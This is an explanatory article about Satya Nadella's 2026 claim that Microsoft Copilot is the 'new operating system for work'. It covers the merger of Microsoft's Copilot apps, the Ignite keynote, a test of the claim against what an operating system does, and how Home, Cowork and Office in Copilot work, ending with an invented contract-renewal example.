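# Satya Nadella's pitch of Copilot as the "new OS for work"

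## Copilot and the Ignite 2026 announcement

Copilot is Microsoft's artificial-intelligence assistant, offered to the public and sold to organisations for use at work. On 17 November 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called it "the new operating system for work" in the opening speech of Ignite, the company's yearly conference for customers and partners. He had first used the phrase in a post on 25 September, the day Microsoft announced a rebuilt Copilot app.

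An operating system is the software that runs a computer and the other programs on it, as Windows does on most office PCs. Copilot is an app that runs on top of such systems, so calling it the "new OS for work" is a comparison. Judging that comparison takes some knowledge of what Microsoft has put into the app and how the parts came together.

### Microsoft 365 and the products named Copilot

Copilot does most of its office work on material that people keep in Microsoft 365, Microsoft's subscription bundle for organisations. The bundle includes Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook for email and calendars, Teams for meetings and messaging, file storage, and the tools IT departments use to administer it all. An organisation buys a licence, or seat, for each employee, and Microsoft has roughly 450 million commercial seats, according to the technology writer Ken Yeung (2026) in *Microsoft Ignite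 2026 Keynote*. In the company's Ignite announcement, *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, Jared Spataro (2026), who runs marketing for Microsoft's workplace AI, wrote that Microsoft 365 holds more than 19.5 exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) and that customers add 90 billion emails, 15 billion Teams messages and 10 billion files every week. Much of the case for Copilot is based on its access to this data, because an assistant is more useful at work if it can search where the work is already stored.

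Copilot depends on language models, which are programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next. This lets them answer questions, summarise documents and write computer code. An agent is an AI program that uses other software to carry out a task in several steps. If a manager wants a briefing on a customer, a chat assistant drafts one from whatever the manager pastes in, while an agent can look up the old emails, take the sales figures from a spreadsheet and save the finished document in the right folder.

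OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, supplied the models behind the first Copilot products. Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and eventually committed $13 billion, according to Jeremy Kahn's *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race* (Fortune, 2026). Microsoft has since added models from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Employees can now choose between the two companies' models where their employer allows it, or leave the choice to a setting called Auto.

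By the start of 2026 Microsoft was using the name Copilot for three main products. One was a chatbot for the general public that competed with ChatGPT. Microsoft 365 Copilot was for employees and had a limited free tier and a paid one. GitHub Copilot is an assistant for software developers; GitHub is the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code. Judson Althoff, who heads Microsoft's commercial business and holds a pilot's licence, told Kahn, "The only thing worse than not having a copilot is having more than one." He conceded that sharing one name between the consumer and business products had confused people.

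None of the three was doing as well as Microsoft had hoped. The consumer chatbot had stalled at about 20 million weekly users, according to press reports that Kahn cites, while ChatGPT was on its way to 900 million. GitHub Copilot had once led its field, but developers moved first to Cursor, a start-up's product, and then to Anthropic's Claude Code. The version for employees was selling more slowly than Microsoft wanted. In January 2026 Anthropic also released Claude Cowork, an agent that could operate office software, including Microsoft's own Excel and PowerPoint. The merger that followed was largely an attempt to fix these problems, and Nadella's pitch of a new operating system came at the end of it.

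### How Microsoft merged the apps in 2026

Nadella first merged the consumer and business Copilot teams into one organisation, in March according to Kahn. In a memo to employees, which Microsoft published as *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, Nadella and Suleyman explained that AI products were moving from answering questions to carrying out multi-step tasks, and that Microsoft needed to go "from a collection of great products to a truly integrated system". Nadella divided that system into the Copilot experience (what the user sees and touches), the platform beneath it, the Microsoft 365 apps and the AI models.

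Jacob Andreou, who had joined Microsoft in 2025 after working at the social-media company Snap and the investment firm Greylock, took charge of the Copilot experience for consumers and businesses and reported directly to Nadella. Charles Lamanna, Ryan Roslansky and Perry Clarke took charge of the Microsoft 365 apps and the platform. Mustafa Suleyman gave up responsibility for the consumer chatbot to concentrate on building Microsoft's own models. Lamanna described the aim to Kahn as "one backend, one brain" for home and work.

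Nadella also wanted the new organisation to build an agent that runs all the time. It was modelled on OpenClaw, a free program that an independent developer, Peter Steinberger, had released in November 2025. OpenClaw turns any language model into an agent that works on its own for long periods, and to be useful it needs access to its owner's systems, payment details and passwords. Nadella admired it but told a San Francisco conference in March that Microsoft could not release such a program, because people would regard it as "Microsoft launching a virus". Andreou's group had to produce a version that a company's IT department could accept.

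Microsoft showed the result, Scout, in June at Build, its conference for software developers. The company's one-line introduction, listed beside its *Copilot Cowork is now generally available*, was "Your always-on personal agent". At the same conference, Nadella first promised a Copilot "super app", a single app that combines functions otherwise spread across several.

Nadella made the promise more definite on 29 July, when he spoke to investors about Microsoft's quarterly results. "Copilot is evolving rapidly from chat to Cowork to Autopilots," he said, as quoted in *Satya Nadella Confirms Copilot “Super App” is Coming Soon* on Thurrott, a news site that follows Microsoft closely. He said Microsoft would combine these with coding "in one super app" that quarter. OpenAI had just merged its ChatGPT and Codex desktop apps, and its president, Greg Brockman, admitted the result was "kind of a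 mess". Thurrott doubted that Microsoft would do better, given how often Microsoft had redesigned its existing Copilot apps.

Microsoft had two Copilot apps. Microsoft Copilot was for consumers, while Microsoft 365 Copilot served both consumers and businesses and had begun as the Office app, a launcher for Word, Excel and other Office programs. In mid-August Microsoft started to combine them into the app that Nadella would soon compare to an operating system, beginning with a small group of users. Sebastian Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft begins to merge consumer and enterprise Copilot apps*, described the changes those users would notice: different navigation and sign-in, a colour cue to tell work accounts from personal ones, and a new name, Microsoft Copilot, for what had been the Microsoft 365 app. Consumers lost the most, because from 18 August Microsoft began to withdraw Copilot Podcasts,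 Group Chat and Deep Research from their version. Yeung thinks these features had not caught on and that Microsoft wanted to concentrate on people at work, which fits the order of events.

Executives demonstrated the finished design to corporate customers on Wednesday 23 September, and Spataro announced it publicly that Friday. Its three headline parts were Home, Code and Autopilot (formerly Scout). Word, Excel and PowerPoint would also run inside the app. GitHub Copilot stayed outside the merger. According to the announcement, which Kathy Gibson reprinted in *Microsoft debuts new Copilot app* (2026), Code uses the same underlying technology as GitHub Copilot, but professional developers were to keep using GitHub Copilot for their daily work.

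In a post on X that accompanied the launch, Nadella wrote that Microsoft was "building Copilot as a new OS for work". He described it as covering all AI models, all kinds of task and "every form factor". A form factor is a kind of device, such as a phone or a laptop. Ana Maria Constantin (2026) quotes the full sentence in *‘A new OS for work’*. Within days, the news site TechSpot used the label in a headline, *Microsoft wants Copilot to become an "OS" that writes your documents and manages your work*.

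Nadella called the product a super app in July and an operating system in September, but the main change between those dates was in the description. Fortune had first reported the plan for the super app in May, and in August Herrera listed its planned contents as chat, GitHub's coding assistant, Cowork and an agent known internally as Autopilot. The app Microsoft launched matched that plan, apart from the separate future of GitHub Copilot.

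### The keynote of 17 November

Ignite opened on a Tuesday at the Chase Center, a basketball arena in San Francisco. According to Wade Tyler Millward in *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026), Nadella began by apologizing for an outage that had cut off Outlook and Teams the week before, then turned to the company's mission and products.

Microsoft used the operating-system line in three places that day, with small differences in wording. On stage Nadella called Copilot "the new operating system for work"; Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint*, quotes those words without the sentence around them. The screen behind him showed the shorter "new OS for work", which is visible in the photograph at the top of Ross Kelly's *Microsoft wants to make Copilot the 'new OS for work'* (2026). The company's written statement was more careful: "We think of Microsoft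 Copilot as the new operating system for work" (Microsoft, 2026). The claim was slightly stronger than in the September post. In September Microsoft was building "a" new operating system, and by November Copilot was "the" new one. The change from "a" to "the" may mean little in a speech, but only the earlier wording indicated that the work was unfinished.

The line was part of a larger theme that Nadella called the "frontier ecosystem". In the AI industry, "the frontier" means the most capable models at a given time. Nadella began with Microsoft's mission of empowering every person and organisation, and said that today it came down to one question: "how do we collectively build out that frontier ecosystem?" Microsoft's stated goal is for every organisation to benefit from progress in the best models while keeping what makes it distinctive. Nadella broke this into three commitments: people's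 ambitions should stay at the centre, organisations should own their intelligence and what they learn, and customers should be able to trust the technology. He placed the idea of Copilot as an operating system under the first, arguing that AI should serve people and start with the work they are trying to do.

Microsoft is betting that models from different laboratories will become more or less interchangeable, Kahn reported in May, and that business customers will pay for the office software, data stores and security tools around them. Althoff said companies will not replace all of that "every time a new model drops". Spataro made the same point at Ignite, arguing that no single laboratory is best at everything and that customers should not have to pick one. If Microsoft is right, whoever owns the layer between employees and the models is in a strong position, and "operating system" is a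 natural name for that layer. The outcome is still uncertain, as OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to build business platforms of their own.

Nadella attached the phrase to a long list of products. These are the parts inside the Copilot app:

- Home is the opening screen, where Chat and Cowork come together.
- Chat answers questions and drafts text in conversation.
- Cowork turns a request into a plan and carries it out across a person's apps and files.
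- Office in Copilot is Word, Excel and PowerPoint running inside the app.
- Code builds working apps from plain-language requests.
- Autopilot is an agent that keeps working in the background on a role and goal that its user has given it.
- Workspaces are shared spaces for a team, its agents and Copilot itself.

Four more products sit behind the app, and most employees will rarely see them:

- Work IQ finds what matters for a task in an organisation's emails, meetings, chats and files.
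- Microsoft IQ is the wider platform that joins Work IQ to business data, knowledge sources and the web.
- Copilot Managed Runtime hosts the apps that people make with Code.
- Agent 365 is the service with which an organisation registers, limits, audits and costs its agents.

In the keynote, Nadella also announced a Salesforce plugin for Copilot. Other announcements included extensions for sales, legal, finance and customer service, new Microsoft models and a security system made of agents. Canal-AR's *Satya Nadella presentó a Copilot como el nuevo sistema operativo del trabajo*, an Argentine report whose headline repeats the operating-system pitch, also lists a new chip, the Maia 300.

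Microsoft calls a feature "generally available" once it is finished and on sale, though a customer may need a particular licence to use it. The Frontier programme, which is separate from the "frontier ecosystem", gives organisations early access to unfinished Copilot features. Microsoft first released Cowork through the programme, calls it the fastest-growing feature in the programme's history, and later made it generally available. A private preview is a narrower trial, open only to a limited set of customers.

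In September, almost everything new was still at an early stage of release. According to Millward's *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* (2026), Home was due to reach the Frontier programme within weeks and Code at the end of the month, while Autopilot was due to enter private preview. By the day of the keynote, Spataro wrote, Home and Office in Copilot were generally available and Code would follow in the coming weeks. Autopilot, the part that goes furthest beyond a chat assistant, began to reach Frontier customers that day.

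## What "operating system for work" can mean

"Operating system" has a strict technical meaning and a looser one that people use in business. Copilot fits the looser meaning much better.

In the technical sense an operating system, such as Windows, macOS or Android, has six main jobs:

- It shares out resources, dividing processor time and memory among the programs that need them.
- It runs programs, which includes starting them, stopping them and keeping one that crashes from bringing down the rest.
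- It stores data in files and folders and finds them again.
- It enforces permissions, so that a user or program can open some things and not others.
- It gives people an interface, such as a desktop with windows and a taskbar.
- It gives developers a platform, meaning a fixed set of functions that their programs can call on. A developer who wants to print a page calls the system's print function and never has to write code for each make of printer.

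Doing these jobs on most office PCs also gave Microsoft a commercial advantage. People who switched on a PC started in Windows, and software companies had to write for Windows to reach them. In the business sense, an operating system is the layer where work starts and on which other companies must build. Many office workers start the day in Outlook, but it isn't an operating system in this sense because a software company can ignore it and still sell to them.

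Nadella has long thought of Microsoft as a platform company. "I always say we are a platform-first and a partner-first company," he told resellers and other partners in 2024, as quoted in CRN's *Microsoft’s Nadella At Ignite 2024*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, he described turning what Microsoft had done with Microsoft 365 and its Azure cloud into a platform where any company could build AI that improves as it learns.

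### Earlier slogans and similar names

Microsoft has used operating-system language for several products in the past two years, and other companies use it too.

The closest predecessor of the 2026 pitch is *Ignite Keynote*, in which Nadella (2024) called Copilot "the UI for AI" and said it was "rapidly becoming an organizing layer for work". The first slogan covers only the user interface, which is one of the six jobs. The second covers more, and Nadella explained it with much of what he would announce again in 2026: every employee would have a Copilot, one Copilot could have thousands of agents, and the IT department would have a system for controlling them. He argued that even an agent that works by itself sometimes needs a person's attention, and that it would ask for it through Copilot.

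He also told the audience that having to go to one business application at a time "just goes away". Adobe, SAP, ServiceNow and Workday were among the companies that had built agents or connectors for Copilot. His colleague Callie August then showed on stage how she would prepare for a sales meeting by questioning a series of agents, including one from LinkedIn, and pointed out that she had never opened her customer database. This is already the business sense of an operating system, in which work starts in Copilot and Copilot draws on other companies' software. Much of the news in 2026 was that Microsoft had built more of this system.

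In November 2025 Microsoft instead used the term for Windows, which is an operating system in the technical sense. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) describes Windows as evolving into "an operating system for people and agents", the idea behind the label "agentic OS". Microsoft planned to add connectors that would let an agent reach apps and files with the user's consent, and a separate workspace where an agent could operate software under its own identity without disturbing the user.

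Microsoft wrote that companies that want to use agents widely need "an operating system designed for it, not a patchwork of apps and middleware", and that the answer was not "about adding another layer". (Middleware is software that sits between the operating system and other programs.) That argument is awkward for the later pitch, because Copilot is an app that Microsoft now presents as the layer between employees and AI models. The two positions are compatible if Windows controls what agents do on a PC while Copilot coordinates work across devices and the cloud, but Copilot would then rely on a real operating system for some of the hardest work.

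Microsoft continued to promote Windows as the home of agents after it began promoting Copilot as an operating system. At Build in June 2026, it pitched Windows as the best platform for building agents of every kind, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm that follows the company. Forrester's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) highlighted Microsoft Execution Container, a new Windows feature that confines agents so they cannot do damage across the system.

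Project Aion came closer to a literal Copilot operating system. Leaked materials from 2024, described in Windows Central's *What is Project Aion?*, show a working prototype built from a modified version of Microsoft's Edge browser. It had a taskbar, and its Start menu ran on Copilot and carried the Copilot icon. Users typed or spoke into a single box to find files, open web apps or hand over a task. Copilot also sorted their recent activity into groups they could reopen with one click. Because Aion ran only web apps, Copilot could read everything open. People who needed an older Windows program would have used it through Windows 365, Microsoft's service for streaming a PC from the cloud.

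Even Aion was mostly a shell, the part of an operating system that people see. It could run on top of Windows 11, Android or a slimmed-down version of Windows called Win3. When it ran on Windows 11, as Pureinfotech's *Microsoft’s leaked Project Aion isn’t Windows 12* explains, Windows still looked after the hardware, drivers and security. TechSpot judged the project most likely dead, since the footage was about two years old, and Microsoft has never confirmed plans to release it. In September, though, TechSpot thought that Nadella's "new OS" sounded a lot like Aion and that the demonstration video for the new Copilot app closely resembled parts of it. (Microsoft has since reused the name. Aion 1.0, as Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Tools News* (2026) reports, is a family of small language models that run on a PC.)

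Project Solara, which Microsoft announced at Build 2026, includes an operating system in the technical sense. The Next Web's *Microsoft just announced a new operating system for devices* (2026) describes a lightweight system for devices that run agents and have no app store or ordinary desktop. Microsoft built it on the open-source version of Android rather than on Windows, which gives it access to Android's drivers and compatible hardware. The two trial devices are a wearable badge and a small desk unit, and the companies testing them include Best Buy, CVS Health, Levi's and Target. An agent draws its own screen to suit the device, perhaps one button on the badge and a fuller layout on the desk unit. Copilot is one of several agents that run on Solara, not the operating system itself.

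"Super app", Nadella's earlier term for the rebuilt Copilot, is a more modest description than "operating system". At Build he mentioned only in passing that the super app would bring coding "to all knowledge work", as quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026). Gathering functions in one place mainly matters to users. The Next Web's *Microsoft is merging its many Copilots into one AI ‘super app’* (2026) treated the July plan as tidying up and asked whether one Copilot would be better than five. An operating system also has to matter to other software companies. The line between the two is not sharp, since the Chinese super app WeChat lets other companies run small programs inside it.

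"Work OS" was a marketing label before Microsoft took up the idea. Monday.com, which makes project-management software, has sold its product under that name for years, and Salesforce has described its messaging app Slack as an operating system for work. Both companies mean an operating system in the business sense, a place where a team plans its work and connects its other tools. The headline of InfoQ's *Recap of Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) uses monday.com's phrase, calling Copilot "the Work OS". Microsoft's claim is more ambitious, mainly because Microsoft also owns the office programs, the file storage and, on most office PCs, the actual operating system.

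### Which Microsoft product does which job

The table sets each job of an operating system beside the Microsoft product that comes closest to doing it for work in Copilot.

| Job | Microsoft product | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing out resources | Auto, the setting that picks an AI model for each task | Loosely. Auto decides how much AI a task gets, while Windows or another system still divides up the processor and memory. |
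| Running programs | Copilot Managed Runtime, Autopilot and Office in Copilot | Partly. They cover agents, apps made with Code and three Office programs. Most other business software runs outside Copilot. |
| Storing data | Microsoft 365 file storage and mailboxes, which Work IQ searches | Weakly. The storage belongs to Microsoft 365 and existed long before Copilot. |
| Enforcing permissions | Agent 365 and Microsoft's security products | Well, but these are separate products that also cover agents from outside Copilot. |
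| Offering an interface | Home | Well. This is what the app is mainly for. |
| Giving developers a platform | Copilot Studio (Microsoft's tool for building agents) and plugins | Partly. Other companies can build for Copilot, but few have to. |

Auto, the most interesting of the loose fits, resembles a conventional operating system's scheduler, which decides which program may use the processor next. Auto picks a model and a level of effort for each task and, as Spataro describes it, weighs quality, speed and cost. This rationing matters because computing power for AI is expensive. But Auto allocates a service that runs in data centres, on machines that have their own operating systems.

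The claim that Copilot can run programs, as an operating system does, is stronger than it was a year ago. Code builds apps and tests them in a sandbox, a sealed-off area where a faulty program can do little harm. A company can host these apps in its own Microsoft 365 tenant, its private section of Microsoft's cloud. Autopilot has its own identity, memory and workspace, according to Constantin. These are close to the account, storage and desktop that Windows gives a human user.

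Permissions show a difficulty with the whole comparison, which is that it depends on what "Copilot" means. Microsoft has products that manage permissions, but they are not part of the Copilot app. InfoQ places the new controls on agents' identity, behaviour and cost in Azure (Microsoft's cloud), Foundry (its toolkit for AI developers), Entra (its sign-in service) and Defender (its security software). The app alone does one of the six jobs well and part of two or three others. Nearly every job is covered if "Copilot" includes everything Microsoft connects to the app, but then the claim is that Microsoft's business software as a whole works like an operating system, which is easier to defend and much less new.

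Outside companies can build more on Copilot's developer platform than they could a year ago. By May 2026 Copilot Studio offered a way to extend Work IQ and agents that can operate a computer's screen, according to a summary of the update from Microsoft. Whether these companies need to build for Copilot to reach office workers depends on how many of those workers start their work there.

### Three tests

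Another way to judge the comparison is to look at what depends on what.

Word runs without Copilot, and Microsoft's website, including the page that carries Spataro's announcement, still lists the two as separate products. Word can also run without Windows, on a Mac for example, but it always needs some operating system. It doesn't need Copilot or a substitute for Copilot. Copilot mostly depends on Word, because so much of what people ask it to write has to end up as a Word document. The exceptions are Autopilot agents and the apps that employees make with Code, which people create through Copilot. If these became a large part of office work, Copilot would have programs of its own, as Windows does.

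Copilot also runs without Windows. It opens in a web browser, and C# Corner's *Microsoft Rolls Out Copilot Fall Release* shows that the consumer version already ran on iPhones and Android phones. When Copilot's Researcher agent gained the ability to operate websites, Microsoft ran it on Linux cloud PCs. Copilot doesn't need any particular operating system, but it always needs one to run on, so in the technical sense it is an application.

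In the business sense, this independence is an advantage. A layer that works on every device can reach people Windows can't, which is presumably why Nadella's September post mentioned "every form factor". Microsoft faced the same strategy from Netscape in the 1990s. It saw Netscape's web browser as a threat to Windows, because if programs ran in the browser, the choice of operating system would matter less.

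Whether a rival's agent can get the same rights as Microsoft's own depends on the product. Windows is fairly open. In 2025 Microsoft offered the makers of outside agents the same kind of connectors as its own agents. Its examples were Anthropic's Claude and a general-purpose agent called Manus, which could both fetch a user's files once the user agreed. *Microsoft seeks to be AI's center of gravity again* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Nadella brought Peter Steinberger on stage at Build 2026 to announce that OpenClaw would be integrated into Windows. Solara also accepts outside agents if their makers use Microsoft's toolkits.

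Copilot is harder to assess. Employees can choose an Anthropic model inside it, but that model works within Microsoft's agent and under Microsoft's rules. Agent 365 comes closer to letting in a competitor's own agent. Microsoft's *From idea to deployment* (2025) promised that it would manage agents built on other companies' platforms and equip agents with "many of the same apps and protections as people". That promise covers only "many" apps and protections, and it doesn't say that a rival's agent will be treated the same as Cowork or Autopilot. A competitor would want to know whether its agent could start from Home, search through Work IQ as freely as Microsoft's agents do and keep working in the background on the same terms. Until Microsoft commits to that, a competitor has good reason to build its own starting point.

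### The pitch as six premises

Copilot is not an operating system in the technical sense, so the pitch has to be judged in the business sense. Microsoft has not set it out as a formal argument, so the six premises below are reconstructed from what its executives have said and from what would have to be true for Copilot to become the layer where work starts and on which others build.

1. **One starting point is worth moving to.** Spataro argues that people have had to ask, delegate, build and follow up in different tools, and that "you were the glue holding it all together". Employees must find the single app enough of an improvement to change long-standing habits. If they keep opening Outlook and Teams first and visit Copilot now and then, it is a useful assistant and nothing more.

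2. **Agents and apps can run from it.** The old Office app was also a single starting point, but it only launched other programs. Copilot has to finish real work, reliably enough that people hand over tasks without redoing them.

3. **Microsoft's work data give better context.** Many companies can offer a good model, so Microsoft's advantage would have to come from the emails, meetings and files in Microsoft 365, and from Work IQ's ability to pick out the relevant ones. It is not enough for Copilot to have this material. Its answers must be better than those a rival's agent gives after a customer connects it to the same mailbox.

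4. **Organisations can trust it.** Nadella (2026), in *Building the frontier ecosystem*, names trust as one of Microsoft's three aims. An agent that can read a company's files and send messages can do more damage than a chatbot, and a company that starts all its work in one place has a bigger problem when that place fails. Nadella conceded part of this after the November outage: "I know we have work to do," he told the Ignite audience, as Millward reported.

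5. **Customers will pay.** Most people get Windows with their PC and rarely think about its price. Copilot's more capable agents carry a charge that rises with use, so every task that moves to them adds to the bill. The work has to be worth more than it costs, and finance departments have to be able to see that it is.

6. **No rival takes the place first.** OpenAI and Anthropic also want to be where people start work, and Herrera listed a Copilot that trails its rivals among the problems that have challenged Microsoft's early lead. Microsoft has the advantage of being installed in most large companies already. But its customers can use a competitor's agent on the same PCs, and sometimes on the same files.

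If the first two premises fail, there is no new layer. If only the last fails, Copilot could still be a good product that sells well. It could even be "a" new operating system for work, as Nadella put it in his September post, but not "the" new operating system for work, as he put it in November.

The data premise is also in tension with the test about rivals' rights. Other companies are more likely to build on Copilot if Microsoft gives their agents full use of Work IQ, but the more access it gives them, the less its own agents gain from the data. Microsoft faced a milder version of this problem with Windows, because it also sold programs such as Word that competed with other companies' Windows programs. It could still make money from Windows when a customer bought a rival's word processor, because the customer needed Windows to run it. A customer who prefers Claude can open it in a browser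 and doesn't need Copilot.

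## One starting point: Home, Cowork and Office in Copilot

Microsoft first brought Copilot to most office workers by adding it to programs they already used. In September 2025 it gave all users of Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and OneNote access to Copilot Chat beside their open document or inbox. *Copilot Chat comes to the Microsoft 365 apps* (Patton, 2025) called this "a unified chat experience".

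In the new Copilot app, Word, Excel and PowerPoint run as modules inside Copilot, which used to be a side panel in Office. Dariusz Hałas describes this as a reversal of roles in *Word, Excel i PowerPoint trafiają do wnętrza Copilota* (2026), an article for the Polish magazine iMagazine. Microsoft wants AI to become the entry point to its office software, according to the AFP report in New Vision, *Microsoft integrates Word, Excel deeper into Copilot* (2026).

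The first premise of Nadella's pitch is that people will find the new arrangement worth moving to.

### Home

Home opens with one text box, where people type every kind of request, from a quick question about yesterday's meeting to a job with a dozen steps. Chat and Cowork also share one history. In an example from Microsoft's *Home* (2026), a user can find Chat's morning meeting recap alongside the larger job they gave Cowork later.

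Auto then picks the model and the level of effort, which is roughly how long the model works on the problem before it answers. Finding the date of a meeting needs very little effort. More effort usually helps with harder problems, such as comparing 40 supplier contracts, but it uses more computing power.

Auto does more in Cowork, where jobs are longer. According to Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026), a separate model called Microsoft-Decision-1.1 sets the effort at every step. Auto can also split a complex job among subagents, which work on separate parts at the same time. For a report on a company's competitors, for example, each subagent can research one competitor, using whichever model suits that part, and Cowork then combines the results into one brief. Only Frontier customers had these two features in November.

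Users can override Auto's choice of model, and in Cowork they can also set the effort themselves. The list of models keeps growing. In the week before Ignite alone, Microsoft added OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, along with a faster mode for two older models, Claude Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol. Few people in sales or HR will want to keep up with this, so a good automatic choice is useful. But when an answer is poor, an employee can't easily tell whether Auto picked the wrong model or allowed too little effort, or whether Copilot missed a file. Auto's choices can also affect the employer's costs, because Microsoft charges for Cowork by use.

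Auto also detects requests in Chat that need more than an answer and shows a card suggesting that the user send them to Cowork. Copilot transfers a request only if the user agrees, and it includes the relevant parts of the conversation so they don't have to explain the task again. Unlike the subagents, this feature was generally available in November.

This handover is probably the most useful result of putting Chat and Cowork together. With two separate tools, people have to know in advance which one a job needs, and many have little idea what an agent can do. Microsoft admits that "the hardest part of delegating is often knowing what to hand off". People can learn this from well-timed suggestions as they work, though they will start dismissing the suggestions if they appear too often.

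Home also has Projects, which keep related conversations, Cowork tasks and finished files together. A user adds instructions and sources to a project once, and Copilot looks there before it searches the rest of their work data. Projects were generally available at Ignite too.

Today, a view in Home, is the feature there most likely to change how people begin the day. It automatically gathers what needs attention from mail, the calendar, Teams, meetings and Cowork tasks. It also prepares drafts and proposals, such as email replies, which the user can review and approve on the spot. If Today works well, people who now check three programs to find out what is urgent could do so in one place.

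Very few people could try the Today feature in November. According to Millward, Microsoft planned in September to start a private preview in October and also bring Today to Outlook and Teams. At Ignite it was still in private preview for Frontier customers, in Copilot and Outlook, and Microsoft warned that the design might change. Most customers could therefore ask for things from Copilot's starting point but could not yet see there what needed doing.

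### How Cowork carries out a task

When it first announced Cowork, Microsoft called it "the execution layer for Microsoft 365", meaning the part that carries work out. Users start a job by describing the result they want. Microsoft's examples include a finance team that needs forecasts from several workbooks turned into a memo for the board, and a legal team that wants a stack of agreements checked against its standard terms. Frontier customers can also start from a suggestion. Cowork uses Work IQ to look through a user's email, meetings and Teams chats, then lists likely tasks below the text box, such as preparing for tomorrow's customer call.

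Cowork then turns the request into a plan and works through the steps. For the finance memo, it has to find the right workbooks, take the forecasts from each, work out where they differ and write an explanation. Much of this happens inside Microsoft 365, but plugins let Cowork use other systems. With the Sales plugin, for instance, it can draw on a company's customer database, even if that database comes from another supplier. Administrators decide which plugins their organisation may use.

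Copilot needs the user's go-ahead at several points. A job moves from Chat to Cowork only if the user agrees, a suggested task starts only when somebody picks it, and drafts that Copilot prepares in Today need approval. Hałas notes that an IT department can also use Agent 365, the service for managing agents, to require a person to approve important operations. Deciding how many approvals to require is difficult, because an agent could send a customer the wrong price without any, but requiring one for every edit would save hardly any time.

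The user ends up with something they can work on, usually a document, spreadsheet or presentation. The Brand Kit feature applies the company's colours, fonts and writing style from the first draft, which saves a dull job for anyone whose slides have to match a corporate template. Cowork can also turn a result that people need every week, such as a tracker, into a small app.

Microsoft opened Cowork to Frontier customers on 30 March 2026, along with improvements to its Researcher agent (Mousicos, 2026, *Microsoft Unveils Copilot Cowork and Researcher Agent Upgrades*). It released Cowork generally on 16 June.

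Cowork shares its name with Anthropic's Claude Cowork, and the two companies presented the June version together, according to *Microsoft makes Copilot Cowork open to everyone* (Moore, 2026). But Microsoft's Cowork doesn't rely on Anthropic alone, since it also offers OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's November round-up of Copilot features (Microsoft, 2026), that month's releases included an edition for US government bodies that uses OpenAI models hosted in Microsoft's government cloud. This fits Microsoft's bet that models will become interchangeable. If Anthropic raised its prices or kept its best models for its own product, Microsoft could move Cowork's work to another supplier.

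### Word, Excel and PowerPoint inside Copilot

Office in Copilot produces a real Word document from the start, which makes Cowork and Chat more useful because people don't have to copy the results into another program to finish them. Copilot already had a place to write, called Pages, but Microsoft built it from Loop, its tool for shared notes. In *Copilot Chat Arrives in Microsoft 365 Apps* (2025), the specialist blog Office 365 IT Pros judged Word a more sophisticated word processor than Pages.

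*Introducing Office in the new Microsoft Copilot app*, Microsoft's October announcement, describes a user asking Copilot to turn research notes into a launch brief. The finished document opens next to the conversation. The user can then ask Copilot for "a table comparing the three rollout options" or edit the text by hand with the usual Word controls. Colleagues can open the same file, add comments and write at the same time, and everyone sees the changes as they happen.

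They all work on one file, so nobody has to merge drafts later. The file is in OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage, and keeps its formatting, comments, sharing permissions and version history. The version history matters more when an AI is one of the editors, because people can restore an earlier version if Copilot spoils a paragraph. The app's Library section lists recent files, including those made in the ordinary Office programs, and people can open any of them next to Copilot.

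Microsoft says the Copilot app offers full Word, Excel and PowerPoint editing and syncs changes to the regular apps. If so, the main difference is that people in the Copilot app start with a request and get a file, while in Word they start with a file and can ask Copilot for help.

Office in Copilot covers only three programs, so Outlook, Teams and OneNote remain separate. Microsoft also expects some people to keep using the standalone programs, since it promised in its October announcement that users can switch to them without losing context.

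Office in Copilot may also be limited on phones. Early in 2026 Microsoft changed the Android version of the app so that it only previewed Office files. Users could ask Copilot about a file but had to open Word, Excel or PowerPoint to edit it, according to Microsoft's *Preview and chat with Word, Excel, and PowerPoint files* (2025). Microsoft's November round-up describes Office in Copilot without mentioning particular devices, so a company whose staff work mainly on Android phones would need to check that the feature works on them before planning around it.

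In September, Office in Copilot went first to individual Microsoft 365 subscribers and businesses in the early-access programme. GadgetBond's *The Copilot app can now create and edit Office documents* (2026) reported the launch on 10 October, and general release came in November.

It also replaces the separate Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents that Microsoft began to release inside Copilot in February 2026. These agents created files through a conversation and required the customer to have Anthropic's models switched on. Microsoft will retire all three by the end of December because Chat can now create and edit documents directly, according to Topedia Blog's *Retirement of the Word, Excel, and PowerPoint Agents in Copilot* (2026). The app will be simpler without them, but a company that trained its staff to use the agents in the spring will have to retrain them less than a year later.

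### An illustrative contract renewal

The following example is invented, to show how the parts fit together. Dana manages customer accounts at a cleaning company. One customer pays £40,000 a year, and its contract ends on 31 January. What Dana needs for the renewal is in three places:

- In a string of emails, the customer complains about missed evening visits.
- A pricing spreadsheet applies the company's standard rise of 5 per cent.
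- In a Teams meeting, Dana's director offered to limit the rise to 3 per cent if the customer signs for two years.

Dana opens Home and asks where things stand with the renewal. Chat summarises the emails and the meeting. She then asks for a renewal letter with the new price, a list of the complaints and what the company promised to do about each, and a covering email. Auto recommends Cowork for this, and Dana agrees. Her request and the summary carry over to Cowork.

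Cowork plans the job. It has to collect the emails, find the meeting record, take the current price from the spreadsheet, calculate the new one, and write the letter and email. If Dana's company is in the Frontier programme, one subagent could sort the complaints while another works on the price.

The letter opens in Word beside the conversation. Dana asks Copilot for a warmer opening and corrects a date by hand. A colleague from legal opens the same file and comments on the notice period. When both have finished, Dana reads the covering email and sends it herself.

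The important check is the price. A 5 per cent rise makes it £42,000, and the 3 per cent that the director offered makes it £41,200. If Cowork uses the standard rate from the spreadsheet and misses the director's offer, the letter will quote £800 a year too much and break a promise to a customer who is already annoyed. The wrong letter will look just as professional as the correct one. Dana can catch the mistake because she was at the meeting, but a colleague covering for her might not.

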